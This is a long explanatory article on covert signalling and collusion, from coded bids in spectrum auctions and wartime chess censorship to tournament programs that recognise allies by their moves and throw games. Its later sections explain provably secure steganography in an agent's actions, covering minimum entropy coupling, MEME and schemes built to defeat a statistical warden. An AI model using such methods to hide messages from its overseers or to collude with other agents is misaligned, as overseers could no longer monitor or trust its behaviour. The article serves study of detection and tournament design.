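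It is harder to show that signalling caused the lower prices. Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the government lost between $12 million and $18 million on the licences that companies won directly through signalling, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They suspected a larger loss from rivals who did not bid at all because they feared retaliation. That is plausible, but companies that signal may also pay less because they are better at finding bargains. The researchers, who had advised the Justice Department, called their evidence circumstantial and said that the apparent signals could be coincidences.

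### Fines, lawsuits and preset prices

In March 1997 High Plains asked the FCC to reject 32 of Mercury's licence applications, according to the FCC's *Applications of Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997). That October the FCC proposed fining Mercury $650,000 in a notice titled *Mercury PCS II, LLC*. The fine came to $50,000 per signal, according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*.

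In November 1998 the Justice Department sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century. *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) quotes the department's antitrust chief, Joel Klein, who called the coded invitations "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone". The companies settled without admitting anything. For ten years, they could not include any number or code that identified a licence in a bid, unless the FCC required it. The department had considered seeking damages but decided that a trial would cost too much and that it might lose.

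By then the FCC had already made the codes impossible, as RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings* pointed out. The FCC's new software calculated an increment for each licence after every round, and companies chose only how many increments to add. At first they had nine options, so the price could carry at most 3.17 bits. Signalling also became more expensive. With a 10 per cent increment on a million-dollar licence, each extra step would cost $100,000, while the old codes had cost less than $1,000.

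Preset bid increments did not stop bidders from retaliating without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave had been outbidding each other for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid more to recover Harrisburg, and when NorthCoast bid once more for Canton, NextWave gave up Canton. NorthCoast's bids ended in its usual 011, so the signal was its choice of Harrisburg.

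### Postal chess in wartime

Some chess players compete by post, sending one move at a time on a card, and a game can last months or years. In 1943, American and Canadian censors began to target these games because they feared players were using them to send messages to the enemy, according to Vice, which cites a 1991 article in a chess magazine. The censors blotted out the chessboard on cards sent to or from American servicemen, so the opponent couldn't see the move and the game had to stop.

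Sending a hidden message in the moves would have been very slow. Stanley's encoder hides about 4 bits in each move. At that rate, a card with one move would carry less than a letter of the alphabet, and a ten-letter word would take 12 cards. A drawing of a whole position could carry more, up to 64 bits if each square is either empty or occupied, though many such drawings wouldn't look like real games.

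The best-known spy story about a chess diagram appeared in *Everybody's Magazine* in 1918. An actress in France gave a foreign diplomat a chess problem to pass on to players in his country. The French authorities supposedly intercepted it and found that the pieces matched the positions of their reserve troops on a map divided into 64 squares. A ScienceBlogs article on chess codes retells the story, but its writer did not know whether it was true.

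Other stories show how easily chess notation arouses suspicion. According to a biography that ScienceBlogs cites, the world champion Wilhelm Steinitz was playing a match by telegraph from New York against a Russian opponent when the authorities took his moves for a plot to invade America. They arrested him after he added "the mouse is in the trap" to one of them, referring to his opponent's king.

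Graham Mitchell, a senior officer in the British security service MI5, was also a strong postal chess player. MI5 investigated him in 1963 as a possible Soviet agent but found nothing against him. Some people still suspect that a game he played in 1950 contains a code, but nobody has found one. A ScienceBlogs writer doubts there is one, since Mitchell knew that other players would follow and archive the game, and he had easier ways to communicate in secret.

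The censorship has better support than any of these stories, though Vice relies on an account of it that appeared almost 50 years later. Vice found no confirmed case of a spy hiding a message in chess moves.

### Disclosure, fewer choices or a ban

Disclosure interferes least with the game, because bridge partners can keep communicating through their bids as long as their opponents can understand them too. It fails when the partners have a key that their opponents lack, which is why South still didn't know what to lead after East had explained everything. Disclosure would not have helped in the spectrum auction, where everybody could already read the codes. Publicity was part of the problem there, because a company could threaten a rival only if the rival saw the bid and knew who had made it.

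Preset increments removed the codes from bid amounts without requiring anyone to prove what a bidder had intended. The ACBL's limit on card signals works similarly, and standardising outputs applies the same idea in other settings. But an auction with 1,479 licences still has to let companies choose which licences to bid on, and choosing a single licence can carry up to 10.5 bits.

A ban can cover signals that no format would remove, but somebody has to define the offence and then detect it. The ACBL's definition still allows defenders to vary the type of signal, and Cramton and Schwartz had to use their own judgement on hundreds of bids. Bridge officials have an advantage because partners must disclose their methods, so an honest pair can't use an encrypted signal without revealing that it breaks the rules. If the pair is dishonest, officials have only the cards as evidence. The wartime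 censors avoided having to detect signals by stopping the games altogether, which also affected servicemen who just wanted to play chess.

Cramton and Schwartz preferred to make signalling less profitable by attracting more bidders. They suggested extending the discounts for small companies from the F licences, where competition had been stronger, to the D and E licences. The bidding for the Lubbock licence supports their approach. Mercury sent its first coded bid there only after one of its two rivals had dropped out, when a deal with the other was enough to win the licence.

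## Have game-playing programs used moves to recognise their allies?

Unlike bidders in the spectrum auctions, who always knew who had made each bid, a program in a tournament usually sees only its opponent's moves. It can therefore help an ally only if it recognises the ally by its play. Two groups of researchers have won competitions this way and published their methods. Murdoch and Zieliński belonged to a group that entered a Connect-4 competition at Cambridge in 2002, and a team from the University of Southampton entered prisoner's dilemma tournaments in 2004 and 2005.

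### Why losing on purpose wins a league

The Cambridge competition began with a league in which every program played every other. A win earned two points, and a draw earned each side one. The top five programs went on to a knockout stage, and the prize was an Xbox.

Two players can make any game fair by playing it twice and swapping roles. In a fair game, a perfect player can always get at least a draw, so no strategy always wins. If everyone in a league plays perfectly, they all finish level.

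An entrant can break the tie by submitting several programs. Some of them, the Foxes, are there to win. The rest, the Chickens, play for a draw against everyone except a Fox, and lose to a Fox on purpose. Say the league has *x* perfect independent programs, *c* Chickens and *f* Foxes, and that a win earns *w* points, a draw *d* and a loss *l*. If each program also gets a draw against itself, which keeps the sums simple, the totals are:

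| Program | Points |
|---|---|
| Independent | *d*(*x* + *c* + *f*) |
| Chicken | *d*(*x* + *c*) + *lf* |
| Fox | *d*(*x* + *f*) + *wc* |

A Fox finishes (*w* − *d*)*c* points ahead of the independent programs. Under the Cambridge scoring, this lead is one point per Chicken, so a single Chicken would be enough to put a Fox ahead.

Bad players make it harder to win by colluding. Murdoch and Zieliński's worst case is a program they called a Rabbit, which loses to the perfect players but draws with the Foxes, because the Foxes play too safely to beat it. Each Rabbit gives every perfect player an extra point, just as if the two were colluding, so the Chickens have to outnumber the Rabbits.

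Throwing games is much less useful in a knockout, because when two equally good allies meet, one of them goes through either way. It can still help when players beat each other in a circle. Suppose two allies, Alice and Bob, both beat Carol and lose to Dave, but Carol beats Dave. If Alice wins her first match against Carol, Dave knocks her out and then beats Bob in the final. If she loses it on purpose, Carol knocks out Dave and Bob beats Carol in the final. This requires knowing the other players' abilities in advance, so the Cambridge group set out to fill all five knockout places with its own programs.

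### Ten moves to recognise a Fox

In Connect-4, players take turns to drop tokens into a board seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row wins. The organisers changed the rules to let players pass, so that entrants couldn't copy a known winning strategy. Because players could pass, nobody could force an opponent to move, so no program could guarantee a win.

The program could still guarantee a draw. The Cambridge group marked pairs of squares on the board so that the program could block every possible line of four. If the opponent took one square of a pair, the program took the other. No two pairs overlapped, so the program never had to answer two threats at once. The pattern also left it with several equivalent moves on many turns.

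The programs signalled through their choice among equivalent moves, with each move standing for a number according to its column. They shared a secret number that seeded a pseudorandom generator, which determined the move to make. A Chicken ran the same generator and compared its opponent's moves with the expected ones. If they all matched, it identified the opponent as an ally.

The group had considered signalling by delaying moves, but the organisers planned to show the final stages live, and this could have disturbed the timing. The moves themselves always arrive intact, so a Chicken could fail to recognise a Fox only through a programming error. The remaining risk was that an unrelated program would make the right moves by accident.

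The Chicken made its decision after ten moves. By then there were between 960 and 5,760 possible sequences, depending on which types of program were playing, so the moves supplied between 9.9 and 12.5 bits of identification. A stranger using the same defence and choosing at random among the same moves would have at most a 1 in 960 chance of matching the expected sequence. Waiting longer would have made a mistake less likely, but a Chicken that waits too long may no longer be able to lose.

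Real opponents don't choose at random, so a simpler code, such as always making the first move on the list, could have matched another entrant's habit. The pseudorandom sequence made this unlikely. Its generator was fast but basic, and a codebreaker could have attacked it. Murdoch and Zieliński accepted this because nobody was expecting a code, and because processor time could decide a tied match in the knockout.

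### A league table full of allies

Three members of the group entered ten programs each. The rules let them share an algorithm but not code, so each wrote a separate version in a different language. They also added a third type, the Rooster, which beat Chickens and lost to Foxes. Only the two Foxes then had to be carefully optimised for speed, and the four Roosters could fill the other places in the top five.

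| Places | Programs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Foxes | 142 each |
| 3–6 | Roosters | 131 to 128 |
| 7–13 | Independent, searching ahead | 99 to 88 |
| 14–37 | Chickens | 75 to 72 |
| 38–43 | Independent, apparently playing at random | 71 to 54 |

The results are consistent with each pair of programs playing two matches. Each Fox won 58 matches, and 56 of those wins would have come from beating 28 allies twice. If allies had drawn all their matches against each other, the Foxes would have had 86 points. None of the 30 programs would have had more than 87, so all would have finished below the seven independent programs that searched ahead. The group's programs were good at avoiding losses but hardly ever beat a program outside the group, so the Foxes needed the recognition signal to win.

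### A password that costs points

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the iterated game, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

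For the anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, the organisers began inviting people to enter more than one program and added noisy versions, in which a player's move was sometimes switched to its opposite. Noise hurts tit-for-tat because, after one accidental defection, two copies keep punishing each other and their scores soon approach those of random play.

Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how the Southampton team got round this. Each program opened with a fixed series of moves, its code word, whatever its opponent did. One code word identified the team's leader and another its ordinary members. What a program did next depended on what it had recognised:

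| Meeting | What happens after the code words |
|---|---|
| Member and member | Both always cooperate |
| Member and leader | The member always cooperates and the leader always defects |
| Member and outsider | The member always defects |
| Leader and outsider | The leader cooperates twice, then plays tit-for-tat |

Allies could ignore accidental defections because they already knew whom they were playing. The leader scored 5 points a round from each member, apart from accidents, while an outsider could get no more than 1.

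Connect-4 programs could signal by choosing between equivalent moves, which didn't weaken their play. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are never equivalent, so every move of a code word affects the score. Each round of signalling also delays the point at which the leader can start exploiting its allies.

### How long should the code word be?

A code word of *L* moves can take 2^*L* forms, and the team uses two of them. Averaged over all possible choices of code word, an outsider's opening matches one of the two with probability 2/2^*L*. The probability of correctly telling an outsider from an ally is therefore

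*P*d = 1 − 2/2^*L*.

For two allies to recognise each other, both have to play their code words without an error. That means 2*L* moves in all. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, the probability of mutual recognition is

*P*r = (1 − γ)^(2*L*).

Longer code words make the first probability better and the second worse. At 10 per cent noise, the formulas give:

| Length | Telling outsiders apart | Recognising each other |
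|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Rogers and colleagues tested recognition sequences of 1 to 16 moves in simulated tournaments with 200 rounds per game, pitting teams of two to five programs against 18 standard strategies. Without noise, allies always recognised each other, and the best length was about seven moves. Increasing the length from three moves to seven cuts the chance of mistaking an outsider for an ally from 25 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Longer sequences reduce that chance only slightly more, and each extra move uses up a round.

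With noise, the best code word was three moves long. Allies using seven-move code words would have failed to recognise each other in more than three quarters of their meetings, because one or both would have garbled the code word. Three moves were still a poor compromise, since allies missed each other almost half the time and mistook a quarter of outsiders for allies. The best length stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the team or the number of competitors.

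### Correcting the errors

Engineers face the same problem when they send data over a noisy line, and they solve it with error-correcting codes. These codes add redundant symbols to a message so that any two valid messages differ in many places. The receiver picks the valid message closest to what arrived.

The best code that Rogers and colleagues tried, a [15,5] BCH code, turns a five-bit code word into a sequence of 15 moves. Any two of the 32 valid sequences differ in at least seven places, so a sequence with up to three wrong moves is still closest to the one the sender meant.

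At 10 per cent noise, an average of 1.5 moves in 15 go wrong. The probability that no more than three do is about 0.944, and both allies have to be that lucky, so

*P*r = [Σ C(15, *k*) γ^*k* (1 − γ)^(15−*k*)]² ≈ 0.892,

where *k* runs from 0 to 3 and C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* moves go wrong. Three unprotected moves gave 0.531. The chance of telling an outsider apart also rises, from 0.75 to 0.94, because the code word itself now has five bits instead of three.

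Redundancy doesn't always help allies recognise each other. A Hamming code, which turns four bits into seven moves and corrects one error, gave a recognition probability of 0.723. Allies recognised each other slightly less often with two such blocks in a row than with three unprotected moves, because recognition required 14 moves with no more than one error in each block.

The researchers measured how much the codes helped by dividing the leader's score by that of an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same tournament. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so the ratio shows roughly how much its allies added to its score.

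| Programs in the team | Three plain moves | Hamming code | [15,5] code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.043 | 1.055 | 1.062 |
| 3 | 1.079 | 1.101 | 1.120 |
| 4 | 1.112 | 1.145 | 1.173 |
| 5 | 1.141 | 1.184 | 1.221 |

With a team of five, better recognition increased the leader's advantage from 14 per cent to 22 per cent, even though the signal took 12 more rounds. That was close to the team's best result without noise. The leader averaged 2.568 points a round, and the best outsider, a strategy called Gradual, averaged 2.218. The ordinary members let the leader exploit them but still did better than Gradual, averaging about 2.29, because they gained more by cooperating reliably with each other than they lost to the leader.

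The paper also reports how often a member of the team won the whole tournament, but its text and its table disagree. According to the text, a team of two won 3.4 per cent of the time without noise and 70.2 per cent at 20 per cent noise. The table has 0 and 36 per cent. The text's figures come from an earlier version of the work, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, where they belong to a team of three. These are the 2007 table's figures:

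| Programs in the team | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 87% |
| 5 | 90% | 96% | 93% |

Some noise helped the team because it hurt the competitors more. But the table doesn't support the text's suggestion that a small team keeps gaining as the noise rises to 20 per cent.

### The tournaments of 2004 and 2005

The 2004 tournament had no limit on entries, and Southampton submitted four teams of 28 programs, all using the Hamming code. One of its leaders won the noisy event with 13 per cent more points than the best competitor. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered their own teams, noted in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Southampton's 112 programs made up just over half the field of 223. In the event without noise, Southampton took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611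 and 110,511 points, and the best program without a team scored 100,611.

Slany and Kienreich also tried to win by entering many programs. They submitted one called the Emperor with more than 10,000 clones to serve it, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimated that even 100 more would have put them first by a wide margin.

They also worked out how many helpers a mediocre leader needs. Suppose the best independent program averages *A* points a round, the leader averages *B* against outsiders, and each of *m* helpers gives the leader 5. In a field of *n* programs, the leader wins if *B*(*n* − *m*) + 5*m* is greater than *An*, so *m* must exceed *n*(*A* − *B*)/(5 − *B*). With 100 programs, *A* = 3 and *B* = 2.9, five helpers are enough. If the helpers also defect against the independent program and hold it to 1 point a round, three are enough.

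In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton entered one team with the [15,5] code and won the noisy event again, by 5 per cent. Slany and Kienreich's team won the event without noise, where teams took three of the top four places. The other teams did badly when there was noise. Rogers and colleagues credit their error correction for the difference. This is plausible, but the teams also differed in other ways.

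An outsider could also play the leader's code word by chance and exploit every member it met. The Southampton members checked that an apparent fellow member kept cooperating, with some allowance for accidents, and the leader had its own code word, which an outsider would never see when playing a member. Slany and Kienreich's programs repeated their handshake throughout the game. Each time, the leader used two moves to signal whether the next handshake was due in 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds. An impostor that got through one handshake would probably miss the next, and the helper would start defecting.

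### Would a different format have stopped them?

Murdoch and Zieliński compared their league to an election in which every candidate is also a voter. This led them to a remedy based on the single transferable vote. The organisers remove the lowest-scoring programs, cancel all the points that others won against them, recalculate the table and repeat. This eliminates the Chickens early and cancels the extra points the Foxes won against them.

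When they applied this format to the Cambridge results, it eliminated every Chicken but left the Foxes tied with the seven better independent programs, because they all drew with each other. This removed the reward for colluding but did not produce a winner. The format may also have loopholes, since Chickens might influence the order in which other programs are eliminated.

Other researchers had proposed similar formats for the prisoner's dilemma, expecting that members who sacrifice themselves for a leader would score badly and disappear, and that the leader would then lose its supply of points. These formats work moderately well without noise. Rogers and colleagues tested three versions at 10 per cent noise, and their members scored well and didn't disappear.

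A team of five programs took 96 per cent of the wins in the standard tournament. It took 94 per cent in an "ecological" version, where successful programs had more copies in the next round. When the program with the lowest total score was removed after each round, the team won every time, because the weak outsiders went first and the team became a larger share of those left. The team's share of wins fell sharply, to 55 per cent, only when the program removed was the lowest scorer of the latest round. This was mainly because luck mattered more, since one bad round could eliminate any program. Even then, the next most successful program won just 20 per cent.

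A more direct solution is to limit each entrant to one program, and the 2005 competition included a league with that rule. The rule works only if the organisers know who the entrants are. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich had entered two cooperating programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently never noticed.

### Handshakes that evolved

Evolution resembles a tournament in which winners multiply, and theorists had worked out what a password could do in evolution well before these competitions. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called such a password the "secret handshake". In a population where everyone behaves in way A, each individual might earn 1 point per meeting. Two individuals who both chose B would earn 2 points each, but one who chose B while the other chose A would earn nothing, so nobody would gain by switching alone.

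A mutant then appears with a signal that doesn't lower its score. It chooses B when its partner shows the same signal, and A otherwise. It scores 1 against the old population, like everyone else, but 2 against another mutant, so the mutants spread and the inefficient habit of choosing A dies out.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, found that prisoner's dilemma programs had evolved handshakes that nobody had written into them. In their simulations, the programs in a small population play each other. One program then reproduces, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and a randomly chosen program dies. This repeats until every survivor is of the same type. The researchers used artificial evolution to train three simple programs, each to take over a population in which its copies started as half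 the members.

Two of the three programs developed a password. When meeting a copy of itself, one opened with two cooperations and a defection, and the other with a cooperation and two defections. Both cooperated from then on. The defections distinguish these openings from those of the many strategies that begin by cooperating. They also carry a risk, because some opponents never forgive a defection and some punish one made on the first move. Both programs cooperated first and kept their passwords to three moves.

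The handshakes mainly helped with defence. When 13 copies of a program with a handshake faced a single newcomer, they took over the population more than 99 per cent of the time, averaged over all opponents. The third program, which had no handshake, did so 96 per cent of the time, and chance alone would give 93 per cent. The two programs with handshakes did worse than the third as lone invaders of larger populations.

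Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training goal, because programs trained only to score points did not seem to have any. Three training runs are thin evidence for that, especially as the third program had the same kind of goal as the other two and developed no handshake, though some noise in its training may have made a password less useful. Nobody had asked for a signal, but the training rewarded programs that did well alongside their own copies, and a password was one way to do that.

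### How hidden were the signals?

The Cambridge signal was well hidden until the tenth move. Up to then, Willy would have seen a program choosing unpredictably among safe moves, which Murdoch and Zieliński point out isn't suspicious in itself. The behaviour that followed was much easier to notice, because once a Chicken had recognised a Fox, it passed on every turn until it lost. The league table was also odd, since two dozen programs hardly ever lost to a stranger but always lost to the same six opponents.

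Inspecting the winner's code would not have exposed the collusion, because the group had removed all the detection code from the Foxes to make them faster. The Foxes did not need to recognise anybody, since the Chickens were responsible for losing. Murdoch and Zieliński suggested that organisers look instead for players with exceptionally bad luck or sudden changes in skill, but warned that players who expected such checks could prepare for them.

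Southampton's code words were hardly hidden. A program opened every game with the same 15 moves, apart from accidents, whatever its opponent did. In 2006 Rogers and colleagues advised choosing code words as unlike other players' openings as possible, so that noise would rarely make a program mistake a stranger for an ally. A signal that has to pass unnoticed should instead resemble other players' moves. The team had no reason to hide its signals, since the rules invited teams. The university's announcement of the victory, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), described the winners as agents that "collude".

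When the rules forbid collusion, observers can also see it where there is none. In the 2005 league for single entries, Slany and Kienreich's program finished second, 1.2 per cent behind a program called APavlov. They found three programs that had scored lower than one that played at random. Against APavlov, two of the three had played a fixed series of moves and then cooperated while APavlov defected every time, as a helper would.

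But the same two programs had also given way to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, and the two men knew they had not arranged this. Both leading programs made moves meant to restore cooperation after a breakdown, and these moves happened to trigger an exploitable habit in two badly written opponents. Slany and Kienreich concluded that their suspicion was most likely wrong.

They also proved that no general method can decide from the source code of any two programs whether they collude. The proof uses a program that starts its part of the collusion only after some other computation has finished. A method that always detected this collusion could also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. This matters less in practice, because tournament programs have to move within a time limit and organisers can run them and watch. But watching doesn't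 reveal what the programmers intended. Under the definition used in the proof, a program that always defects colludes with one that always cooperates, even if the programmers have never heard of each other.

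## Can a signal leave an agent's behaviour statistically unchanged?

None of a Fox's first ten moves in the Cambridge league looked suspicious by itself, but Willy can also count how often an agent takes each action. To be safe however long he counts, Alice must send a signal that doesn't change those frequencies at all.

### Measuring the difference

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated Willy's task as a choice between two explanations. Either Alice's behaviour follows its ordinary probabilities, *P*C, or it follows the probabilities it has when she is hiding messages, *P*S. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

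*D*(*P*C‖*P*S) = Σ *P*C(*x*) log₂ [*P*C(*x*) / *P*S(*x*)],

where the sum runs over everything Alice might do. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Cachin called a system ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Against a perfectly secure system, Willy learns nothing by watching and might as well guess.

The player in the earlier example makes her favourite move 70 per cent of the time and each of three others 10 per cent. If she signals by using all four equally often, she sends 2 bits per move, while her habit has 1.36 bits of entropy. The relative entropy equals the difference, 0.64 bits per move. If her moves are independent, then after many moves each further one cuts Willy's chance of missing the signal by about 36 per cent.

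A smaller difference takes longer to detect. Suppose the relative entropy is 0.01 bits per action and Willy accepts a 5 per cent chance of accusing an innocent player. Cachin's bound implies that after one action he can catch a signalling player at most about 8 per cent of the time. After 100 independent actions, the limit is about 60 per cent, and it keeps rising with further actions, so Alice is protected indefinitely only if the relative entropy is zero.

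Cachin also allowed for public events, such as the weather or the news, that change what counts as ordinary. For an agent, the equivalent is the state. A robot that normally turns left at one junction and right at another can't swap the two without departing from its normal behaviour, even though its total left and right turns would stay the same.

A perfectly secure system can still carry a useful amount of information. Wang and Moulin proved this in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* for covers made of independent, identically distributed symbols, using a secret permutation that the sender and receiver share. The few perfectly secure schemes before theirs had rates that shrank towards zero.

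The definition depends on describing ordinary behaviour correctly. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly secure if prisoners normally send each other random bits, which no warden would allow.

### A warden with limited time

Cachin's Willy has unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) limits his time and defines security as a game. Willy first samples as much ordinary behaviour as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which is either Alice's encoder or more ordinary behaviour, and he may choose the messages for it to hide. Finally, he guesses which source he has. His advantage is the difference between how often he guesses "encoder" when he has the encoder and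 how often he guesses it when he doesn't. The system is secure if no warden with a realistic amount of time gets more than a negligible advantage.

Under this definition, Alice needs to know little about her own habits. She can use a version of Anderson's scheme for letters, in which a shared key assigns a bit to each sentence and she rewords the sentences that have the wrong one. Here the key and a shared counter assign a bit to anything she might do next. She samples an action from her ordinary behaviour and, if it has the wrong bit, draws once more and uses the second sample whatever its bit. Stopping at two draws keeps the frequencies right, since a third would make rare behaviour slightly too common. Up to about three-eighths of the bits come out wrong, so Alice has to add error correction.

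The method also requires every possible sample to have a probability below one half. If an agent takes the same action 90 per cent of the time, single actions don't meet this condition. If its choices are independent, it could treat each block of seven actions as one sample, since the most likely block, the same common action seven times in a row, has a probability of 48 per cent.

But then the agent must be able to try seven actions, reject them and start again. Hopper and colleagues called this kind of perfect sampling the weakest point of their constructions. They doubted that a person could produce a second sample uninfluenced by the first, and warned that a real warden would exploit a failure to do so. A robot can't take back a turn it has made, but it can simulate turns beforehand if it knows its own policy.

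### Matching messages to actions

An agent that knows its policy can divide its actions among the possible messages. For example, a robot at a junction might normally turn left a quarter of the time, go straight a quarter of the time and turn right half the time. Alice wants to use the robot to send one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| | Left (1/4) | Straight on (1/4) | Right (1/2) |
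|---|---|---|---|
| Message 0 (1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Message 1 (1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each cell gives the probability of a message and an action occurring together. Each column adds up to the robot's usual frequency for that action, and each row adds up to the probability of that message. Any table with these totals is called a coupling. If the robot ignored the message, both rows would be 1/8, 1/8, 1/4. That table is also a coupling, but Bob could learn nothing about the message from the robot's action.

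The information that the action gives about the message is

*I*(*M*; *A*) = *H*(*M*) + *H*(*A*) − *H*(*M*, *A*).

The totals fix the first two terms at 1 bit and 1.5 bits, so Alice conveys the most information by making the entropy of the whole table, *H*(*M*, *A*), as small as possible, which is called minimum entropy coupling. The table above has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so Bob learns 1 bit. The table for the robot that ignores the message has an entropy of 2.5 bits, so Bob learns nothing.

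The fractions come from an example in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024). The encoding still wastes half a bit because turning left and going straight both mean 0. The researchers recover it by treating the two actions as a group and using the choice between them to send more of the message.

Finding the best table is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Fast approximations come within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. That loss can be serious if each action carries only about one bit, and *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) lists it among the approach's main weaknesses.

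### Pictures sent through Pong

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) uses coupling to send messages through the actions of a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. The sender receives a message and plays a game unrelated to it. The receiver then sees the whole trajectory and has to work out the message.

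Rewarding the sender and receiver for both the game and the guess may not be enough for them to learn a code. The researchers explain why with a one-move game in which the sender's three actions earn 4, 3 and 0 points. If the sender first learns always to take the action worth 4, its choice reveals nothing, so the receiver learns to ignore it, and the sender then has no reason to try another action.

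Their method, MEME, separates the two problems. It first trains a policy that earns extra reward for being unpredictable, and a temperature setting controls the size of that reward. Sender and receiver both get a copy of this policy. In each state, the sender couples the policy's action probabilities with the current beliefs about the message, which start out equal for every message. It then picks an action from the coupling's row for the real message and updates the beliefs. The receiver can repeat these calculations from the finished trajectory and choose the most probable message.

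The first test was a walk across a four-by-four grid, from one corner to the opposite corner in at most eight moves. An ordinary reinforcement learner, paired with a receiver that interpreted it perfectly, did well with 8 or 32 possible messages, but with 128 it got the message across only slightly more than half the time. Even with 128, MEME performed at or near the best possible level.

The researchers then sent black-and-white pictures through two video games. In Cartpole, the player moves a cart left and right to balance a pole, and in Pong it moves a bat up and down. Each game had only two actions, so the player had no spare ones to signal with. The pictures were 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) for Cartpole and 22 × 22 pixels (484 bits) for Pong. A coupling table with a row for every possible picture would have more than 10⁷⁷ rows, so MEME split each picture into blocks and at each step coupled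 the block about which the receiver was least certain. At suitable temperatures, every pixel arrived correctly and the player got the maximum score, averaged over ten runs.

MEME also tolerated some interference. When the game replaced 5 per cent of the actions with random ones, the Cartpole player still got the maximum score and the damage to the picture was hard to see. In Pong, the picture stayed perfect, but the player won only about 80 per cent of its games. When half the actions were random, both the play and the pictures were badly degraded.

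Sokota and colleagues later extended the method by sending text written by the language model GPT-2 through the same two games, using policies that had won all 100 test games. In *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck*, Ebrahimi, Chen and Khisti (2024) extended it to a sender that receives only a compressed version of the message.

An important weakness of MEME is that the robot behaves normally only on average over the two messages. The robot's table shows that it always turns right when Alice sends a 1. If she sends a 1 ten days in a row, it will turn right all ten times, which a normal robot would do about once in a thousand tries. Sokota and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only on average over messages. They also suggest that it would let the agent deny having communicated, but this is true only if the messages vary as much as the method assumes.

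Encryption can supply that variety. In the steganographic version that Sokota and colleagues describe, Alice combines the message with a random key so that every encrypted message is equally likely. If she uses a fresh key every day, her repeated 1 becomes a 0 half the time, and the robot's turns return to their usual frequencies. An encoding of this kind is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling.

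### Turning a circle by a secret amount

A watermark raises the same difficulty because its owner wants to embed the same identifying number in an agent's behaviour repeatedly. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) presents a scheme that leaves the action probabilities unchanged for each individual message. It also works when Bob sees only the states and has to infer the actions from them. With watermarks for language-model agents, the detector can generally read the actions directly.

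Alice and Bob both know the agent's policy and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. They also share a secret key, which they use to generate a new random number between 0 and 1 for every step. They treat the numbers from 0 to 1 as a circle, so that 1 meets 0. Each step then works as follows.

1. Alice works out how probable each message looks to Bob after what he has seen so far. She gives each message a stretch of the circle as long as its probability. The middle of the real message's stretch is the message point.
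2. She adds the shared random number to this point, going round past 1 to 0 if necessary.
3. She divides the circle again, this time among the actions, giving each a stretch as long as its probability under the normal policy. The agent takes the action whose stretch contains the shifted point.
4. The environment moves to a new state. For every candidate message, Alice and Bob both work out which action it would have called for and how likely that action was to produce the new state. They multiply the message's probability by that likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1.

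In symbols, the shifted point for message *m* at step *t* is

*w*(*m*) = [*b*(*m*) + ½ρ(*m*) + *u*] mod 1,

where ρ(*m*) is Bob's current probability for *m*, *b*(*m*) is the total probability of the messages listed before it, and *u* is the shared number. If *a*(*m*) is the action that *m* calls for, Bob's new probability for *m* is proportional to ρ(*m*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*(*m*)), where *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after that action. At the end he picks the message with the highest probability. The same calculation on Alice's side requires her to see the states that Bob sees, so she always knows what he still doesn't know.

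### Sending one bit

Suppose the message is a single bit, 0 or 1, and the agent can go left or right. Each message starts with half the circle, so the message points are 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows which way the agent goes with four shifts, first when its normal policy is to go left half the time and then when its normal policy is to go left 90 per cent of the time.

| Shift | Point for 0 | Point for 1 | 50–50 policy: 0 / 1 | 90–10 policy: 0 / 1 |
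|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.85 | left / right | left / left |
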